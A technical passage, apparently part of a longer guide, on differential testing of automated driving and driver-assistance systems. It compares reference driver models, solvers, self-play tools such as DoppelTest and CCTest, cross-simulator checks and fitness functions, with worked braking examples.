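The 4 is the deceleration for comfortable braking, and the 6 is the deceleration for maximum braking. The model subtracts 2 metres from the gap and compares the result with d_safe and d_unsafe. PFS is 0 if the result is above d_safe, 1 if it is below d_unsafe, and changes linearly in between.

The second number, CFS, measures whether the car is about to hit the other vehicle even if that vehicle keeps its speed. For a car that is closing in at constant speed, its limits are

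d_safe = 0.75(v − u) + (v − u)²/(2 · 4)

d_unsafe = 0.75(v − u) + (v − u)²/(2 · 6)

and the model compares them with the full gap. As long as CFS is 0, the driver brakes at 4 · PFS. Once CFS is above 0, the driver brakes at 4 + 2 · CFS, which reaches 6 m/s² when CFS is 1.

The two models behave very differently in the same cut-in. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when another car moves in front of it at 20 m/s (72 km/h).

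| Gap (m) | Time to collision (s) | Model 1 | PFS | CFS | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | No braking | 0.44 | 0 | 1.8 m/s² |
| 30 | 6 | No braking | 1 | 0 | 4 m/s² |
| 8 | 1.6 | Full braking | 1 | 0 | 4 m/s², then harder as the gap closes |

If the reaction starts at a gap of 8 metres, model 1 needs about 8.8 metres to match the other vehicle's speed, so it hits that vehicle. Model 2 needs less than 8 metres because its delay is shorter, so it avoids the collision. A tester would therefore classify this scenario as unpreventable using model 1 but preventable using model 2.

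At high speed the order can reverse, because model 1 brakes harder. Suppose a cut-out reveals a stationary vehicle, and both drivers start to react at the same moment. At 60 km/h, model 1 needs 42 metres to stop and model 2 about 40. At 120 km/h, model 1 needs 121 metres and model 2 at least 125, so neither model is the stronger reference at every speed.

Driver models need very little computation, and the regulation refers to a free software implementation of model 2. They also receive exact positions and speeds, so they never fail to detect a vehicle. The tester should decide whether this advantage over a camera-based system is fair. If the system under test collides because it recognised the other vehicle too late, the discrepancy shows that a driver who saw the vehicle in time could have stopped, but not that the braking software was at fault.

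The car's assumed braking limit also has to suit the road. On a wet road, a real car may be unable to brake at 7.6 m/s². If the tester leaves this value unchanged, model 1 will avoid collisions that were physically unavoidable, so its runs can't be used as evidence that a collision was avoidable. The regulation allows testers to add parameters such as friction, but its table covers only dry roads.

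A driver model can crash in a scenario where the collision was avoidable. Under the regulation, automated systems are expected to prevent some collisions that its human standard classes as unpreventable. A search that discards every scenario in which the driver model crashes will therefore miss some failures that a faster system could have avoided. Wang, Guo and colleagues warn that a system can match a model less competent than a good driver and still be unsafe, and that an overcautious model sets a standard so conservative that it undermines the car's mobility.

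How the tester describes the scenario can also change the verdict. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) took 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 decelerations from recordings of German motorways. They simulated each with ten starting headways, from 0.2 to 2 seconds, and with four driver models, including versions of the two above. Then they replaced the recorded movements with a few parameters, for example by assuming that a vehicle cutting in keeps a constant speed, and repeated the simulations. Some runs changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse, and the size of the effect depended on the type of scenario, the driver model and the safety criterion. Their version of model 1 waits 0.6 seconds after time to collision falls below 2 seconds, which differs from the regulation's values, so testers should check the values in a ready-made driver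 model before using it.

These models have a narrower use for driver assistance. They cover three motorway situations and no pedestrians, so they could not have served as a reference for PeVi. They also drive the car continuously, whereas emergency braking intervenes only at the last moment. Model 2 is already slowing down at a gap of 60 metres, but an emergency brake that did so would be a nuisance. A tester can therefore reasonably compare whether both cars avoid the collision, but not when they start to brake.

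### What later UN rules require

United Nations Regulation 171 sets separate rules for driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed together with a driver. The driver remains responsible for the car at all times and must constantly monitor it.

For automated driving, the benchmark of a competent driver has spread beyond lane keeping. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the text of a new Regulation 185. It covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. UN News (2026) reports that automated driving must be at least as good as a competent human driver's. A draft global regulation from January 2026 sets the same standard, a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Regulation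 185 was not yet in force at the start of October 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object within six months of 30 July 2026, the date of the United Nations (2026) notification.

The new benchmark seems to leave the choice of driver model open. A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Under the amendment, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply this concept, may combine several approaches, and need not assume that any one approach is better. A tester can still use the values in Regulation 157, but shouldn't present them as the required standard for every automated system, let alone for driver assistance.

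### A solver that knows the whole scene

Unlike a human driver, who has to react to what other people do, a planner in a simulation can use the other vehicles' future movements to search for a path that avoids them all. If it finds a path that the car could physically follow, the collision was avoidable.

In *A2CoST*, Wang, Xu and colleagues combine a logic solver with two searches to find such paths on a motorway. They write the traffic rules in answer set programming, a language in which the programmer states rules and constraints and a solver finds combinations of facts that satisfy them all. Under one rule, a car that accelerates in one time step is 1 m/s faster in the next. A constraint forbids collisions. The procedure has four steps.

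1. The tester specifies the starting position, speed and lane of every vehicle, and a goal for the car under test. In the experiments, the goal was to overtake all the others.
2. The solver plans manoeuvres for every vehicle, including a stand-in for the car under test, so that the stand-in reaches its goal and nobody collides. This excludes scenarios in which the other vehicles box the car in from the start.
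3. The system under test replaces the stand-in. A search varies the other vehicles' manoeuvres, for example by starting a lane change up to one second earlier or later, and reduces the minimum distance until the system under test collides.
4. The other vehicles repeat exactly the movements that led to the collision, and the stand-in returns. The program tries random timings and accelerations for its planned manoeuvres until it gets through without a collision.

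The path from step 4 is the witness. It comes after the collision search, so it confirms a failure but doesn't guide the search towards avoidable failures.

The solver's plan from step 2 makes a collision-free path likely but does not guarantee one, because step 3 changes the traffic. The published procedure sets no limit on step 4, so a tester has to add one. If step 4 reaches that limit, the collision may still have been avoidable. For instance, the stand-in can only brake at 2 to 4 m/s², so step 4 may miss a case where avoiding the collision requires an emergency stop.

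The team ran the method with three other vehicles from three starting situations, and also found an avoidable collision in a run with five other vehicles. The system under test was a pair of simple formulas, one for speed and one for lane changes. In CARLA, a more detailed simulator, the method also found avoidable collisions for a learned driving system. To check whether the traffic was realistic, the team compared its accelerations with those recorded on a US motorway. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the method scored 0.96, against 4.32 for random search and 4.71 for a method based on reinforcement learning, in which the attacking vehicles learn by trial and error. The team built both comparison methods itself because it could find few usable public implementations.

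The solver's greatest weakness as a reference is that it uses information about the future. The stand-in may change lanes two seconds before another vehicle starts to move over, when no driver would have a reason to do so. A discrepancy then proves that a safe path existed, but not that a good system would have found it. The tester can reduce this advantage by requiring the stand-in to drive exactly like the system under test until the danger becomes visible. The method is also limited to straight, one-way motorways. Its main simulator uses simplified physics, so the tester should check that the path also works with the real car's dynamics.

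### Independent systems and majority votes

A system from another manufacturer shares less code with the system under test than an earlier version does, so it can reveal faults that the earlier version would share. It also takes the most work to set up, because the tester must get access to the software, connect it to the simulator and provide the sensors it expects. If the second system comes with its own car, a discrepancy may be due to better tyres or a wider camera view.

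As with compilers, a discrepancy between two systems does not show which one is faulty, even if the car and the sensors are the same. One manufacturer may have chosen to brake early and accept more false alarms, and the other to brake later and have fewer. If one car collides and the other does not, the safe run can still show that the collision was avoidable.

A majority vote among three or more systems works for verdicts such as "collision" or "no collision", but not for manoeuvres. If one system passes an obstacle on the left, another passes it on the right, and a third stops, there is no majority, and the average of the first two paths leads into the obstacle. A vote on verdicts can also mislead. If two of three systems collide because both use similar cameras and miss the same pedestrian, the vote makes the collision look normal. The third system's run still proves that the collision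 was avoidable, so a tester who wants such a witness should ignore the vote. Each added system also means more runs per test.

### AmbieGen's simplified model

An option that needs much less computation is to write down the expected behaviour and estimate departures from it with a simplified model of the system. AmbieGen, a test generator by Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), does this for lane keeping, obstacle-avoiding robots and smart thermostats. For lane keeping, the expected behaviour is that the car stays in its lane. The search favours roads on which the simplified model strays far from this behaviour and roads that differ from one another. The full simulator, which can take minutes per scenario, then runs the resulting scenarios.

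In the search, a discrepancy is only a prediction that the real system will have trouble. The simplified model reduces the number of simulations needed, as the surrogate models in the PeVi study do, but its formulas come from a description of the system rather than from earlier runs, so it is likely to be wrong wherever the description leaves something out. With a model that omits tyre slip and the camera, the search may try sharp bends but never a gentle bend with worn lane markings. The expected behaviour can also be wrong. For example, a car expected to stay in the middle of its lane is driving well if it moves over to give a cyclist more room.

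### Letting the system under test drive every vehicle

Some methods don't need a second system. They have the system under test drive every vehicle, so a collision can't be another driver's fault.

Huai, Chen and colleagues present DoppelTest in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*. It runs several copies of Apollo 7.0 in one scenario and gives each copy the exact position, direction and speed of the others. If two copies collide, at least one must have driven badly. An evolutionary search varies the routes, start times, traffic lights and pedestrians. It favors scenarios with small distances between copies, crossing routes, and many different driving decisions and violations.

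In 240 hours, DoppelTest produced 165 scenarios with violations. The team checked each by hand and attributed 123 to Apollo, in eight categories. Of these, 41 were cases in which Apollo reacted too late to a change of direction, and 33 were cases in which it rolled slowly over the line at a stop sign. In the other 42 scenarios, a pedestrian walked into a slow car that had right of way. The pedestrians followed fixed routes and ignored traffic, so the argument about blame did not apply to those collisions.

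For comparison, the team ran one copy of Apollo among randomly generated vehicles that kept a constant speed and ignored other traffic. This produced the 1,109 violations that Lu and colleagues cite, none of which were Apollo's fault. In 1,097 of them, another vehicle hit Apollo from behind. DoppelTest found far fewer collisions, but most were worth investigating. A scenario took 47 seconds on average, 36 of them for the simulation, but running several copies of Apollo requires a powerful computer.

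One failure involved three copies. The first car pulled out to pass a stopped car, then halted on the centre line to let an oncoming car through. The oncoming car's lane was blocked, so it tried to go around and halted too. The first car then returned to its lane and hit the car it had been passing, which was now moving at 10 m/s. A search with vehicles on fixed paths could hardly have produced this sequence, because each step depends on a reaction to the one before.

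Even when the same system drives every vehicle, a collision may be unavoidable because two cars start too close together for either to stop in time. *CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) also lets the system under test drive every vehicle, but it only uses starting states from which each vehicle can drive safely. It reports major defects in Apollo, in Autoware (another open-source driving system), and in the built-in autopilots of two simulators.

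The tests use simple situations with few vehicles. At a junction, for example, the car under test meets a vehicle with priority whose route may cross its own, while another vehicle is ahead on the far side. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) explains that the car can follow a caution policy and slow down before the crossing zone, or a progress policy and drive through without hitting the vehicle ahead. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), which describes the underlying method, notes that measuring how the vehicles accelerate and brake can take considerable work.

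Suppose a car 5 metres long approaches a crossing zone 10 metres long at 15 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 22.5 metres to stop.

- If the zone is 30 metres away, the car can stop, so caution is feasible.
- If the zone is 15 metres away and the other vehicle arrives in 4 seconds, the car can't stop, but it needs only 2 seconds to clear the zone. Progress is feasible.
- If the zone is 20 metres away and the other vehicle arrives in 2 seconds, the car can't stop. To clear the zone it must cover 35 metres, and even if it accelerates at 2 m/s² it covers only 34. The tester excludes this case.

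A wrong value for braking or acceleration moves these boundaries, so the tester may include unavoidable collisions or exclude useful tests.

Both methods miss failures that appear only among different drivers. If every copy leaves the same small gap when it changes lanes and allows for that gap when others do, the copies may never collide. But a human driver who doesn't expect such a small gap may brake hard and cause a collision. Vehicles that all drive reasonably also rarely produce the abrupt cut-ins that emergency braking is meant to handle. DoppelTest also bypasses the software that detects other vehicles, so it cannot find failures to detect them.

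Driver assistance adds another difficulty because a system such as emergency braking cannot drive a car by itself. The tester has to put a simulated driver in every vehicle. A collision may then be that driver's fault, so the tester can no longer conclude that the system under test is to blame.

### Matching the reference to the task

A tester can use several references in one campaign. For example, a driver model that needs little compute can run on every scenario during the search, and a solver can then look for safe paths in the few hundred scenarios that ended in a collision.

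| Candidate | Meaning of a discrepancy | Main weakness | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | The update changed the behaviour | Shares old faults | Checking a new release |
| Same system, other settings | The failure depends on the settings | Settings may fail elsewhere | Calibration, conflicts between features |
| Regulation 157 driver model | An attentive driver could have avoided the collision | Three motorway situations, braking only, perfect perception | Lane keeping and motorway braking |
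| Planner or solver with full knowledge | A safe path existed | Knows the future | Confirming that a collision was avoidable |
| Independent system or majority | The systems differ in quality or design | High cost, shared mistakes | Finding faults that all versions of one product share |
| Simplified model (AmbieGen) | The real system may have trouble here | Ignores whatever the model leaves out | Choosing scenarios for full simulation |
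| System under test in every vehicle (DoppelTest) | No second system; a collision between vehicles points to a fault in at least one copy | Misses conflicts with different drivers | Systems that drive the whole car |
| The same, with a safe policy for each vehicle (CCTest) | No second system; a violation points to a defect in the system | Simple situations, needs accurate vehicle data | Junctions, merging and similar conflicts |

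## Giving both systems the same inputs

Comparing a system with a reference assumes that both received the same inputs. In an *open-loop* test, the tester plays back recorded inputs, such as video from a car's camera, and the system's decisions don't affect them. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator carries out the system's decisions, which change its later inputs.

In open-loop testing, both systems can receive identical inputs. *Scalpel* (2025) uses this to find bugs in deep-learning frameworks, the software that runs learned models. It runs the same model on the same driving images under two frameworks, one for cloud computers and one for vehicles, so a difference in the output points to the frameworks.

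In a closed loop, the tester can only give both systems the same scenario description. The inputs match until the systems first act differently.

### What happens when one car brakes 0.3 seconds earlier

In an invented scenario, a car is travelling at 20 m/s when a stationary van comes into view 45 metres ahead. The reference starts to brake after 0.5 seconds and the system under test after 0.8 seconds, and both decelerate at 8 m/s².

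| Time (s) | Reference: distance covered, speed | System under test: distance covered, speed | Distance between the two cars' positions (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 m, 20.0 m/s | 10.0 m, 20.0 m/s | 0 |
| 0.8 | 15.6 m, 17.6 m/s | 16.0 m, 20.0 m/s | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 26.0 m, 12.0 m/s | 28.0 m, 14.4 m/s | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 34.0 m, 4.0 m/s | 38.4 m, 6.4 m/s | 4.4 |
| 3.3 | 35.0 m, stopped | 41.0 m, stopped | 6.0 |

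The two systems receive the same camera images for only half a second. After that, each responds to a different view, so the tester learns little from comparing their commands moment by moment. The tester can still compare the complete runs, in which the reference stops 10 metres from the van and the system under test stops 4 metres from it.

Reactive traffic can distort even that comparison. Suppose a simulated pedestrian is waiting beside the road, 38 metres from where the car started, and crosses at 1.5 seconds if the approaching car is slower than 13 m/s. The reference has slowed to 12 m/s by then, so the pedestrian steps out and the reference stops 3 metres away. The system under test is still travelling at 14.4 m/s, so the pedestrian waits and the car goes past. If the safety margin is the smallest distance to anything in the car's lane, the reference scores 3 metres and the system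 under test scores 4, so the reference gets the worse score even though it braked earlier.

The tester could make the pedestrian step out at a fixed time in both runs, but road users on fixed paths ignore the car. This caused many rear-end collisions in the comparison run for DoppelTest. The tester can also record the other road users' movements in each run and replay them for the other system. If the discrepancy remains with both recordings, it doesn't depend on how the traffic reacted.

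### What to hold fixed

| Setting | What the two runs should share | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | Positions, speeds and the systems' own settings, such as cruising speed | One system has already detected the vehicle ahead when the run starts |
| Random seeds | A separate seed for each road user and sensor | One extra random draw changes everything that follows |
| Traffic policy | The same rules of behaviour, or the same recorded movements | One system meets more aggressive drivers |
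| Sensor noise | The same error at the same time step | One camera misses the pedestrian by bad luck |
| Vehicle dynamics | Mass, tyres, brakes and road friction | Better brakes look like better software |
| Time step | The same interval between updates, with the simulator waiting for each answer | One system receives its information later |

Using the same random seed in both runs does not guarantee that each vehicle and sensor receives the same random values. A seed is the number from which a program generates a sequence of random values, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose a simulator draws one value per step for each vehicle within 50 metres of the car. If the car is slightly further along the road in one run, an additional vehicle may come within range and be given the next value. Every later value then goes to a different vehicle or sensor than in the other run.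 Giving each vehicle and sensor its own seed, and using the same seeds in both runs, prevents this.

The time step matters because a car at 20 m/s moves 2 metres in a tenth of a second. If one system gets new images every 0.02 seconds and the other every 0.1 seconds, the car may be almost 2 metres closer to an obstacle when the second system first gets an image of it. This difference is fair if the real products' cameras have different frame rates, but not if it comes from how the tester connected the systems to the simulator.

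### DiffTest4AV: five versions of openpilot on recorded images

Open-loop testing avoids most of these problems. It suits openpilot, comma.ai's driver assistance system, because its learned model predicts the car's future path from a single camera's images (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2022, *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*). A tester can give several versions of the model the same images and compare the predicted paths.

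Woodlief, Hildebrandt and Elbaum (2025) compared five versions of openpilot on three image datasets in *A Differential Testing Framework to Identify Critical AV Failures Leveraging Arbitrary Inputs*. They expected public datasets to contain rare situations that would take a tester a long time to find otherwise. Such datasets don't say what a car should do in each image, so the comparison between versions has to replace the missing oracle. Their tool, DiffTest4AV, narrows down the differences in three ways:

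- Statistical analysis separates meaningful differences from ordinary variation, since many outputs may be acceptable for the same image.
- A severity grading ranks the differences by how much they matter.
- Sequential analysis looks for differences that persist over time, because a driving system keeps updating its decisions and a brief error may have no effect.

An invented example shows why a tester needs all three. Suppose five versions predict how far to the left or right the car will be in two seconds, and their predictions normally have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. In one image, four versions nearly agree, but the fifth puts the car 0.9 metres further left. That difference is far outside normal variation, and it is severe because it exceeds the 0.85 metres that the car in the lane departure example can drift before touching the line. A difference of 0.4 metres would also be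 far outside normal variation, but much less dangerous. The danger also depends on how long the error lasts. At 20 images per second, an error in a single image affects the car for 0.05 seconds before a new prediction replaces it, while an error that lasts for 40 images gives the car two seconds to follow the wrong path.

The study found severe, statistically clear and long-lasting failures. They merit closer inspection but may not occur in a moving car, because the recorded video continues along the original driver's path even when openpilot would have steered elsewhere. In a moving car, the next image would show the deviation, and the system might correct it. *Verification and Validation of Robotic Systems*, a page from Woodlief and Elbaum's LESS Lab, similarly notes that other parts of the car weaken the effect of manipulated images, which also become less effective as the vehicle's state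 changes.

Open-loop tests can also miss dangerous errors. A constant heading error of half a degree may look harmless in each image, but at 20 m/s it moves the car sideways by 17 centimetres per second, so the car reaches the lane line in about five seconds unless something corrects it. The recording never shows this drift. The datasets may also come from cameras with a different lens or mounting height, in which case a strange prediction may be weak evidence of how openpilot behaves with its own camera.

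### Simulations that give different results each time

A closed-loop test can show whether the car recovers, but only if the result is repeatable. The same system with the same settings may pass a scenario once and fail it the next time. Testers call such tests *flaky*. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) reports that Amini and colleagues found flaky results to be quite common in simulated tests of driver assistance. Possible causes include the timing of messages between the system and the simulator.

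In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with Apollo. They used eight test generators to produce 6,158 scenarios, of which 658 ended in a collision. When they repeated these 658 scenarios nine times, each round reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions (86% to 91%). Only 471 collisions (72%) occurred in every round. The figures cover only scenarios that had already produced a collision, so they don't show how often a scenario that was safe at first would end in a collision when repeated.

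In one scenario, Apollo drove around a stationary car and approached another vehicle waiting at a red light. Sometimes Apollo pulled up beside that vehicle, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit it. In 16 of 20 simulations, Apollo stopped behind the vehicle and avoided the collision.

Suppose a tester compared Apollo with an identical copy of itself on this scenario, using one run each. With a collision rate of 20%, there is a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) that the first copy collides and the second doesn't, in which case the tester would report a discrepancy between two identical programs. It is therefore sensible to run the system under test against itself on a sample of scenarios before the campaign. If 5% of these pairs show a discrepancy, and 6% do in a campaign on similar scenarios, the campaign has found little evidence that the system and the reference differ.

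The 16 safe runs are also useful evidence. They show that the collision was avoidable without any second system.

### How many repeats a tester needs

If a system collides in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing no collision in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Collision rate per run | Runs needed |
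|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

The table can also be used to find which collision rates a series of safe runs rules out. If the reference completes 14 runs without a collision, the tester can rule out a collision rate of 20% or more with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 10%. One safe run may be enough to show that a safe outcome was possible, but many more are needed to show that the reference handles the scenario reliably.

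For safety margins, the number of repeats depends on how much the margin varies between runs. If s is the standard deviation and d is the smallest difference that the tester cares about, each system needs roughly

n ≈ 16 · s² / d²

runs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose the margin varies by 0.5 metres. Detecting a difference of 1 metre takes about 4 runs per system, and detecting one of 0.5 metres takes 16. If the variation doubles to 1 metre, the second case takes 64. The formula is a little optimistic for very small numbers of runs.

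Few testers have time to do this for every scenario. At one minute per simulation, running 1,000 scenarios once on each of two systems takes 33 hours, and running them 16 times takes more than three weeks. Testers can save time by running most scenarios once or twice during the search and keeping the 16 repeats for promising cases.

### DeFT: repeating the decision instead of the whole run

Huai and colleagues found a way to reproduce failures without repeating the full simulation. Apollo has separate modules that exchange messages as they locate the car, detect obstacles, predict their movements and plan a path. The planning module always gives the same output for the same input. But its input varies between simulations because it uses the latest messages it has received, and small delays change which messages those are.

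DeFT records the messages during one simulation and works out which ones the planner used for each path:

1. It discards messages sent after the planner had published the path, since the planner could not have used them.
2. It estimates when the planner read its input, which must be between the message that triggered the planning and the publication of the path.
3. It picks one message of each type from before that moment, favouring recent ones. It never picks a message older than the one of the same type used for the previous path.
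4. It gives these messages to the planner alone and compares the new path with the recorded one, point by point.

The simulations contained 231,463 planned paths. DeFT reproduced 224,888 of them (97%) exactly, while rerunning the full simulation reproduced an average of 1,116 (less than 0.5%). DeFT also reproduced the faulty path for all 658 collisions every time, and it cut the time needed to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%.

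Replaying recorded messages to the planner lets engineers reliably reproduce a known bad decision, but it turns a closed-loop test into an open-loop one. If a new version of the planner chooses a different path, the later messages still describe a car that followed the old path. A module test also passes if the planner no longer produces the faulty path, even if the new path is just as dangerous. The tester therefore still has to run the new version in the full simulator to see whether it avoids the collision.

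### PeVi in two simulators

Repeating a test in one simulator can't reveal an error that the simulator makes every time. To find such an error, the tester needs to compare the results with those from a second simulator. This comparison tests the simulators rather than the driving system, because the same driving system runs in both.

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*. They connected PeVi, the pedestrian warning system, to Pro-SiVIC, a second commercial simulator, without changing PeVi. They also built a plain scene in both simulators, with a straight road, no buildings and no pedestrian shadows. Some differences remained. The pedestrian in PreScan was a man and the one in Pro-SiVIC was a woman, and they wore different clothes and ran differently.

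The team ran the same 150-minute NSGA-II search 40 times in each simulator and collected 400 scenarios from each. They called a scenario critical if the car hit the pedestrian, came within 1 metre of them, or had a time to collision of 0.5 seconds or less. A critical scenario was a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian.

The searches gave similar results in the two simulators. All 800 scenarios were critical, with 229 safety violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC, and the quality of the searches did not differ significantly. The team then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other one.

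| Scenarios | Safety violation in the other simulator | Critical, but pedestrian detected | No longer critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 229 violations from PreScan | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| 171 detections from PreScan | 38 | 114 | 19 |
| 236 violations from Pro-SiVIC | 212 | 0 | 24 |
| 164 detections from Pro-SiVIC | 0 | 64 | 100 |

Only 34% of the violations from PreScan remained violations in Pro-SiVIC, compared with 90% in the other direction. The verdict changed, either to or from a violation, in 189 of the 400 PreScan scenarios but in only 24 of the 400 from Pro-SiVIC. The similar totals had hidden these differences between individual results. Because of the asymmetry, a tester can't summarise the agreement between two simulators in a single percentage.

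The results from the two simulators even suggested different causes. A decision tree built from the PreScan results identified car speeds above 68 km/h, while the one for Pro-SiVIC identified the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only pattern common to both simulators was that PeVi missed the pedestrian in every scenario where the car travelled at 72 km/h or more.

Borg and colleagues also compared the three fitness measurements. The distance between the pedestrian and PeVi's warning area was the most consistent. When they ran the Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan, this distance changed by no more than 1 metre in 87% of cases. Time to collision was the least consistent and changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49% of cases, partly because PeVi reports 4 seconds whenever the sensor misses the pedestrian or the pedestrian stays far away. The team recommends fitness functions that depend as little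 as possible on a simulator's internal models. A tester can, for example, calculate time to collision from the true positions in the simulator instead of taking it from a simulated sensor.

The two simulators also exchanged data with PeVi differently. PreScan did so synchronously, but Pro-SiVIC sent a message every 40 milliseconds whether or not PeVi was ready, and about 20% of the messages were lost. The team ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result. They concluded that the losses had not affected the results, because neighbouring messages contained almost the same data.

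### MultiSim: searching in several simulators at once

Borg and colleagues compared the simulators after the search, which had already used many runs on failures that only one simulator produced. Sorokin and colleagues developed MultiSim, which runs every scenario in several simulators during the search. They tested three lane-keeping systems that use learned models, with pairs of simulators from Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

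MultiSim computes a separate fitness value for each simulator and also tries to keep the difference between the two values small. For example, the safety margins on road A might be −0.4 metres in the first simulator and −0.3 metres in the second, while those on road B are −0.9 and +0.6 metres. A search in the first simulator alone would rank road B higher. MultiSim also takes into account that road A causes a failure in both simulators and that its margins are almost equal. Agreement can't be the only goal, because it is also perfect on a road where the car is equally safe in both simulators.

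Sorokin and colleagues call a failure *valid* if the system also fails on the same road in another comparable simulator. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. Digital siblings, an earlier method that runs a separate search in each simulator and then combines the results, reached 65%, but MultiSim found up to 3.4 times as many valid failures. MultiSim found its first valid failure sooner than digital siblings with BeamNG and Donkey, but later with BeamNG and Udacity. With a surrogate model that predicts when simulators will disagree, the search skipped some runs and found its first valid failure sooner.

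A failure that appears in two simulators isn't necessarily valid, because both may share an unrealistic tyre model that produces a failure that would never happen on a road. A failure that appears in only one may be real if the other can't represent its cause. Borg and colleagues note that PreScan concentrates on vehicle physics and Pro-SiVIC on sensors, so a failure caused by glare on the camera might appear only in Pro-SiVIC, and a tester who automatically discards disagreements would miss it.

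The most informative check in differential testing is to run both the system under test and the reference in both simulators. If the system collides and the reference stops in both simulators, the difference between the two systems doesn't depend on one simulator's peculiarities. If this happens in only one simulator, the tester should first find out what that simulator does differently, for example by comparing braking distance and the moment of detection.

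## Turning the comparison into a fitness function

Running a scenario on both systems gives two safety margins, h_S for the system under test and h_R for the reference. The evolutionary algorithm has to rank scenarios, so the tester must decide which combinations of margins should rank highest. Each scenario has one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | h_S | h_R | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | Positive | Positive | No failure, though the system may have come much closer to one |
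| Only the system fails | Negative | Positive | The system failed where a safe run was possible |
| Only the reference fails | Positive | Negative | The system did better; if the reference is an earlier version, the update helped |
| Both fail | Negative | Negative | The collision was unavoidable, or both systems have a fault |

The last outcome is the hardest to interpret because the two margins alone don't show whether a collision was avoidable. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* that existing studies lack a principled way to tell avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones, and they propose benchmarks that formally define the difference. A tester who steers the search away from scenarios with this outcome saves simulation time but may miss faults that the two systems share.

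### Three scores

Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller observe that researchers had proposed fitness-guided search for driving tests without addressing how to construct a suitable fitness function, and they provide templates for doing so. With a reference, there are three obvious candidates:

- The *unsigned difference*, |h_R − h_S|, is high whenever the two runs differ, whichever system did better.
- The *signed difference*, h_R − h_S, is high when the system did much worse than the reference.
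- The *witness score*, min(h_R, −h_S), is the smaller of two numbers: the reference's margin and the amount by which the system fell short. It is positive only when the reference is safe and the system is not.

These invented margins, in metres, show how far the rankings can diverge.

| Outcome | h_S | h_R | Unsigned difference | Signed difference | Witness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 2 | 20 | 18 | 18 | −2 |
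| Only the system fails | −3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Only the reference fails | 4 | −6 | 10 | −10 | −6 |
| Both fail | −14 | −2 | 12 | 12 | −2 |

The tester is mainly looking for scenarios like the one in the second row, but the unsigned difference ranks it last. The signed difference corrects only one of the three mistakes, by moving the reference's failure to the bottom. It still ranks the second row below a scenario in which both cars were safe and one in which both crashed, because it measures the distance between the margins and not whether zero lies between them. The witness score ranks the second row first.

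The witness score also indicates how far the margins can be wrong before a verdict might change. If the score is 2 metres, both verdicts are sure to stand as long as each margin is wrong by less than 2 metres. If it is 0.1 metres, a verdict could easily change when the tester repeats the runs.

### A car closing on a slower one

In another invented scenario, a car is closing at 10 m/s on a slower vehicle that keeps its speed. The driver or system reacts after t seconds and then brakes at a m/s². During the delay the gap shrinks by 10t metres, and during braking it shrinks by a further 10²/(2a) metres before the speeds match. The safety margin is what remains:

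h = gap − 10t − 100/(2a)

The system under test has t = 1.5 and a = 6, so it needs a gap of 15 + 8.33 = 23.33 metres. The reference uses the values of driver model 1 in Regulation 157, t = 1.15 and a = 7.6, but leaves out the gradual build-up of braking. It needs 11.5 + 6.58 = 18.08 metres. Only the system crashes at gaps between 18.08 and 23.33 metres.

| Gap (m) | h_S | h_R | Difference, signed or unsigned | Witness score |
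|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −13.33 | −8.08 | 5.25 | −8.08 |
| 15 | −8.33 | −3.08 | 5.25 | −3.08 |
| 19 | −4.33 | 0.92 | 5.25 | 0.92 |
| 20.71 | −2.63 | 2.63 | 5.25 | 2.63 |
| 23 | −0.33 | 4.92 | 5.25 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 6.67 | 11.92 | 5.25 | −6.67 |
| 40 | 16.67 | 21.92 | 5.25 | −16.67 |

Lengthening the gap by one metre adds one metre to both margins, so the difference is 5.25 metres at every gap. It therefore can't guide a search towards 20 metres rather than 40, and a search that uses it does no better than random search. The witness score rises by one for every metre the gap shrinks from 40 towards 20.71, because the system's run becomes more dangerous. It also rises for every metre the gap grows from 10 towards 20.71, because the reference comes closer to avoiding the collision. The search can therefore find the right range from either side.

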